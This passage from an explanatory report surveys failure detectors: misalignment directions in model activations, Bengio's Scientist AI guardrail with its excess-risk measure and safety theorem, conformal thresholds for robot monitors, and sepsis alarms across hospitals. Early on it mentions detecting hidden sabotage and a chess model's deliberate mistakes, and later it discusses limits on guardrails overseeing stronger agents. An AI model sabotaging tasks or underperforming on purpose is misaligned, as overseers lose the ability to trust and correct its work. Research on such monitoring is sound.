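Changing the activations changed the behaviour, which is better evidence for a shared representation than a successful probe alone. Ying and colleagues' general truth direction did not pass a similar test. The misalignment results support the moderate claim, where the family consists of versions of one model.

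These results don't show that a probe along this direction would make a good harm classifier. Removing a direction can stop a behaviour even if the direction is poor at sorting individual texts, since it may also vary for harmless reasons, such as when a model writes dialogue for a villain. The direction also seems to describe the character the model has taken on. A friendly model that explains how to crack a password because the user asked nicely may show no sign of a toxic character, and the same goes for a well-meaning model that gives dangerous medical advice by mistake.

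A detector of this kind might therefore be more useful for checking whether fine-tuning has damaged a model than for screening requests. A direct test would be to train a probe on models that give bad medical advice and measure its zero-shot AUROC on hidden sabotage or on the chess model's deliberate mistakes. Even a good result would apply to only one family of models.

### Estimating the harm of any action

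The most ambitious proposal would replace separate classifiers with one system that estimates the probability that any proposed action will cause harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, calls this system the Scientist AI. Used as a guardrail, it would check another AI's proposed actions and block any whose estimated probability of harm crossed a threshold. This probability is close to the ideal predictor's h_k, with "harm" as the failure set.

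The system would learn how the world works, including how people and other AIs behave, and use that knowledge to predict what an action leads to, instead of looking for features that harmful texts have in common. A designer could define the harm in a sentence. In principle, such a detector could transfer to any field, because it would work out the dynamics, the policy and the outcome from scratch each time.

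An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, 2024), considers how such a system should act when it is unsure which theory of the world is true. Suppose three plausible theories put the chance of harm from an action at 1%, 2% and 30%. Their average is 11%, but if one of the three is true and nobody knows which, only the highest figure is certain not to understate the risk. Acting on the highest figure, however, means that one far-fetched theory can block a useful action. The guarantee is also only probabilistic, because the true theory might not be among those considered.

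*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the design. Its central part, the Predictor, assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Before training, a separate process rewrites most source texts as records of who claimed what. For example, "The solution is safe" becomes "the manufacturer wrote that the solution is safe", and whether it is safe becomes an unknown that the Predictor has to estimate. This is meant to make the Predictor explain what people write instead of imitating it.

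Training rewards the Predictor for explaining a fixed set of data and never for what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that it then has no reason to shade its estimates in order to bring about an outcome it prefers. A guardrail uses the estimates to compare the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it stays silent:

excess risk = log(odds of harm if it answers) − log(odds of harm if it stays silent)

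If the chance of harm is 0.1% when the system stays silent and 0.2% when it answers, the odds double and the excess risk is 0.69. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer. The measure depends on the relative change in risk, so an answer that raised a risk from one in a billion to one in a million would score 6.9, ten times as much.

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would allow serious harm even with the guardrail in place:

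chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those with a similar training error, before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues don't measure either number, but they argue that R is tiny because causing a serious harm would take many false reassurances that all fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those reassurances.

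The theorem does not cover much of what would worry a user of a failure detector, including mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, single errors that are enough to cause harm, deliberate misuse, and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. It also measures safety against the best estimate that the data and starting assumptions allow. If the data contain too little about a new hazard, that estimate may be too low, and even a perfect Predictor would report it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the data are good enough. Transfer to a new domain therefore still depends on what the training data cover.

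Several steps in the design are also unproven. The process that rewrites the sources exists only as a list of requirements. Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the data would be claims, so the Predictor would get little direct practice at judging whether a claim is true. Bengio and colleagues respond that training would make it estimate the truth of each claim as part of explaining why somebody made it, but they treat this as an assumption to test. They also concede that a network might hold beliefs it never expresses in words, which is also a problem for lie detectors.

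The definition of harm is another weak point. The Predictor can estimate whether an action will lead to an injury, but Bengio and colleagues don't promise that it will converge on moral truth. If people disagree about whether an outcome is harmful, someone still has to choose a definition, just as someone has to write the rules for gpt-oss-safeguard.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from its theorems that using the Scientist AI to filter requests to a more powerful agent cannot reliably block every harmful request. Under the original Scientist AI proposal, the guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. The paper adds that if a trusted system of equal intelligence exists, there seems little reason to use the untrusted one. A possible reply is that judging a plan can be easier than devising it, as checking a proof is often easier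 than finding one. That reply is weakest for plans whose harm is well hidden.

The Scientist AI is still at the research stage. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA in July, and LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the system will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' models.

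## From a score to an alarm in a new setting

Any detector that raises alarms, including a guardrail, needs a threshold. A detector can rank cases as well in a new setting as in the old one and still be useless there as an alarm, because failures are rarer or all the scores have shifted.

### When failures are rare

Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful runs. If 30% of a robot's runs fail, then in 1,000 runs the detector catches 240 of the 300 failures and raises 35 false alarms on the 700 successful runs, so about 87% of its alarms are correct (240 out of 275).

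Now suppose the same detector monitors a better robot that fails in only 0.5% of runs. In 1,000 runs, it catches four of the five failures and raises about 50 false alarms. Only about 7% of its alarms are right, and an operator has to check 12 false ones for every real one. In general, if p is the share of runs that fail, c the share of failures caught and f the share of successes that set off an alarm, then

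share of alarms that are right = c·p / (c·p + f·(1 − p))

Balanced accuracy is 0.875 in both cases, and the AUROC is also the same, because neither measure depends on how common failures are. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.4% for half of the alarms on the better robot to be right. Raising the threshold enough to achieve that would probably make the detector miss many more failures.

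Researchers usually test detectors where failures are common. In *SAFECAST*'s simulated tests, for example, π0 failed in 36% of rollouts and OpenVLA in 71%. Few people would keep using a robot that failed so often, so the share of alarms that are correct in such tests is a poor guide to the share in everyday use.

### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

Many robot monitors, including *SAFE*, set their thresholds by conformal calibration, which needs only successful runs. In the simplest version, an engineer collects some successful runs that played no part in training the detector and notes the highest score in each. With nine runs, the list might be

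0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.47, 0.62

The engineer then chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate α, say 20%. With n runs, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here k is 8, so the threshold is 0.47, and any run whose score goes above it sets off the alarm.

This works because a tenth successful run, if nothing distinguishes it from the other nine, is equally likely to take any place when all ten are ranked by score. It sets off the alarm only if it comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2/10. The argument holds whatever the scores measure and however they are distributed. Lower false-alarm rates need more runs, and a rate of 5% needs at least 19. With only nine, k would be 10, and there is no tenth score.

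A constant threshold works badly if scores rise during every normal run, as SAFE-MLP's do. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes the usual remedy. The engineer uses 30% of the calibration runs to find the average score at each step, and the other 70% to find how far a successful run's score tends to rise above that average. The threshold is the average plus an allowance for that rise, so it changes over time. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps a constant threshold instead, because a robot in an unfamiliar setting may work faster or slower, and its scores would then no longer line up with the average for each step.

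Conformal calibration guarantees only a limit on false alarms during successful runs. A detector that output random numbers would also meet the 20% limit, but it would catch only about 20% of failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* notes that guaranteeing detection would require either examples of failure or assumptions about the unfamiliar situations.

The limit also holds only on average across calibration sets. With nine runs and α at 20%, about one set in five would give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 30%.

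### Why a new setting breaks the guarantee

The argument about the tenth run assumes exchangeability, meaning the runs would be just as probable in any other order. Repeated attempts at one task by one robot in one room may come close to meeting this assumption, but including attempts from another kitchen may break it.

Suppose brighter light in the new kitchen raises every score by 0.2. The AUROC stays the same, but five of the nine successful runs now go above 0.47, a false-alarm rate of 56%. If the light lowered the scores instead, failures could go unnoticed, as in the earlier example where every score halved.

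The setting can also change without anyone moving the robot. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior among the causes, and recommends refitting thresholds during long use.

*SAFE* calibrates its threshold on familiar tasks and applies it to new ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* does the same and acknowledges that exchangeability then holds only approximately. The rank argument behind the 20% limit requires exact exchangeability, so the false-alarm rate on a new task has to be measured.

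An engineer can recalibrate the detector with a few dozen successful runs from the new setting. The transfer is then no longer zero-shot, but this is often practical because it requires no data from failed runs.

Another option is a threshold that adjusts itself while the detector is in use. A simple rule is

new threshold = old threshold + 0.1 × (A − α)

where A is 1 if the latest score set off the alarm and 0 if it didn't. With α at 5%, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.095 and each quiet step lowers it by 0.005, so the threshold settles where about one step in 20 sets off the alarm. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) confirms that such monitors keep their alarm rate on target under any change of setting, but shows that they also adapt to slow faults.

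For example, suppose a wearing part raises the score by 0.0005 at every step. An increase in the alarm rate from 5% to 5.5% is enough to make the threshold rise equally fast. After 1,000 steps the score has risen by 0.5, but the operator has had hardly any extra warning. The rule also fixes the alarm rate without any information about how many alarms are needed. If 30% of steps were failures, a monitor limited to alarms on 5% of steps could catch at most a sixth of the failures.

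### A good ranking with too many warnings

A detector can raise too many alarms even in the setting where its threshold was chosen. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, 20 times each. It succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with normal images and in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image. The simulated scene, the instruction and the definition of success stayed the same.

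A program logged each failure at the moment the robot grasped the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress. If none of these happened, it logged the moment time ran out. Mahato and Ren then trained a logistic probe on the activations of a middle layer to separate the last 20 steps before a failure from much earlier steps and from successful episodes.

One test compared the probe's scores on the last 15 steps before a failure with its scores on other steps of the same failed episodes, to see whether the former were higher. Another applied the probe, without retraining, to episodes with camera jitter, in which the image was shifted and the exposed edge filled with black. The table gives AUROCs for this probe and two simpler scores.

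| Score | Covered image (used in training) | Camera jitter |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.972 | 0.689 |
| Probe using the difference of averages | 0.654 | 0.635 |
| Disagreement between sampled actions | 0.496 | not reported |

The logistic probe's margin over guessing fell by 60%, and it lost most of its lead over the simpler probe. A third change, to the colours of the image, caused no failures, so it could not test whether the probes detect them.

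Even 0.972 may be too high. Training and test episodes shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have recognised familiar episodes. Mahato and Ren therefore describe the result as separation in hindsight, not as prediction on independent episodes. The camera-jitter test has the same weakness. The probe may also have learned to detect how far an episode had progressed, since failures logged at the time limit always come at the end.

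They next turned the scores into warnings. They set the threshold at the score that 5% of steps in undisturbed episodes exceeded. A warning began after two steps in a row above the threshold and lasted three steps, during which the robot carried out a dummy action. The monitor then paused for five steps. Even the logistic probe, which produced the fewest warnings in undisturbed episodes of any probe they tried, averaged 3.32 per episode.

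These warnings covered only 2.63% of the steps, which implies episodes of about 380 steps. At that length, a 5% allowance lets about 19 steps per episode exceed the threshold, so several warnings are unsurprising. A conformal threshold based on each run's highest score would instead limit the share of runs with a false alarm, though it would probably catch fewer failures.

Some of the 3.32 warnings may have been correct, because OpenVLA failed in 43 of the 100 undisturbed episodes in the main test. But Mahato and Ren set the threshold on the same episodes in which they counted the warnings, so new episodes could produce more warnings.

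### Preparing for changes in advance

*SAFECAST* (August 2026) tries to make SAFE's scores and thresholds more reliable by adding rollouts from altered conditions to the data for both training the probe and calibrating the threshold. To produce these rollouts, it adds distracting objects to a scene or rewords the instruction, then runs the robot policy again and labels the outcomes.

They tested the method on simulated tasks with many kinds of change and on a real Franka arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. The table gives F1 and an area similar to AUROC, both calculated over values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. The area covers only the thresholds reached in the test, so a value below 0.5 does not mean that the ranking is reversed.

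| Policy and setting | F1 if the alarm always sounds | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | Area, SAFE | Area, SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in every row, although the largest gain in area, for OpenVLA, was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But with π0 on the real arm, an alarm that always sounded would have had a much higher F1 than either detector. At α = 0.1, a setting an operator might choose, SAFECAST's F1 on that arm was 0.30, compared with 0.17 for SAFE. If every alarm were right, an F1 of 0.30 would mean catching only about 18% of failures.

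Most of the gain in F1 came from retraining the probe rather than recalibrating the threshold. With π0 on the real arm, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.58 when the developers used altered rollouts only to train the probe, and to 0.45 when they used them only to calibrate the threshold.

The method requires a good guess about what will change. Covering more possibilities does not easily remove this requirement, because adding altered lighting, table surfaces and sentence structures generally gave worse results than using only distracting objects and rewording. The method also required about 60 extra labelled rollouts on the real arm for each policy. Its developers state that it does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

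One of their tests suggests that a probe may not need real rollouts for training. They trained one entirely in simulation and calibrated its threshold on altered rollouts from the real arm. Its F1 on the real arm was 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a probe trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real rollouts. Part of the signal therefore transferred from simulation, but the threshold still needed data from the real arm.

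### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Medicine has a longer record of using failure predictors in new places. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, sells a model that gives every hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays.

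Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. The model raised an alarm for almost one patient in five and still missed 67% of sepsis cases. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of the alarms were correct, so doctors would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

The gap came partly from a change in the definition of failure. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had acted.

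Later work showed how much this timing mattered. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found an AUROC of 0.87 when it used every score up to a patient's discharge. The AUROC fell to 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 with only those from before clinicians ordered tests or treatment. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it had probably learned to detect that a doctor already suspected sepsis, by which point the warning was no longer needed.

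A fixed threshold can also become impractical when the patients change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alarms as COVID-19 arrived. Within about three weeks of the first case, the share of patients who set off an alarm each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alarms rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alarms may have been right. The University of Michigan paused the alarms after nurses reported getting too many.

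Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested retuned copies on about 227,000 hospital visits across four health systems. For each system, they found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
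|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among other visits | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alarms that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version ranks patients much better than the old one, and its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when only scores from before clinicians responded were counted. But no single threshold would suit all four health systems. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

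The definition of sepsis has a similar effect. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy in nine hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on US quality reporting and 0.89 under the one used to train it. With thresholds chosen to balance misses against false alarms, 6.8% of alarms were correct under the first definition and 11.4% under the second. The share was lower under the first definition, despite the higher AUROC, because only 1.2% of visits met it, compared with 2.9% for the second.

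All these figures also depend on what counts as one prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a copy without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. With one score per hospital stay, its AUROC was 0.86, and 14.5% of its alarms were correct. They then checked every hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every correct one. Dutta and colleagues' locally trained copy scored 0.84 in a similar test, so local training may help a lot, although the hospitals and methods differed.

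Many hospitals deal with frequent alarms by muting them for a few hours after each one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute then silences the alarm that would have come in time.
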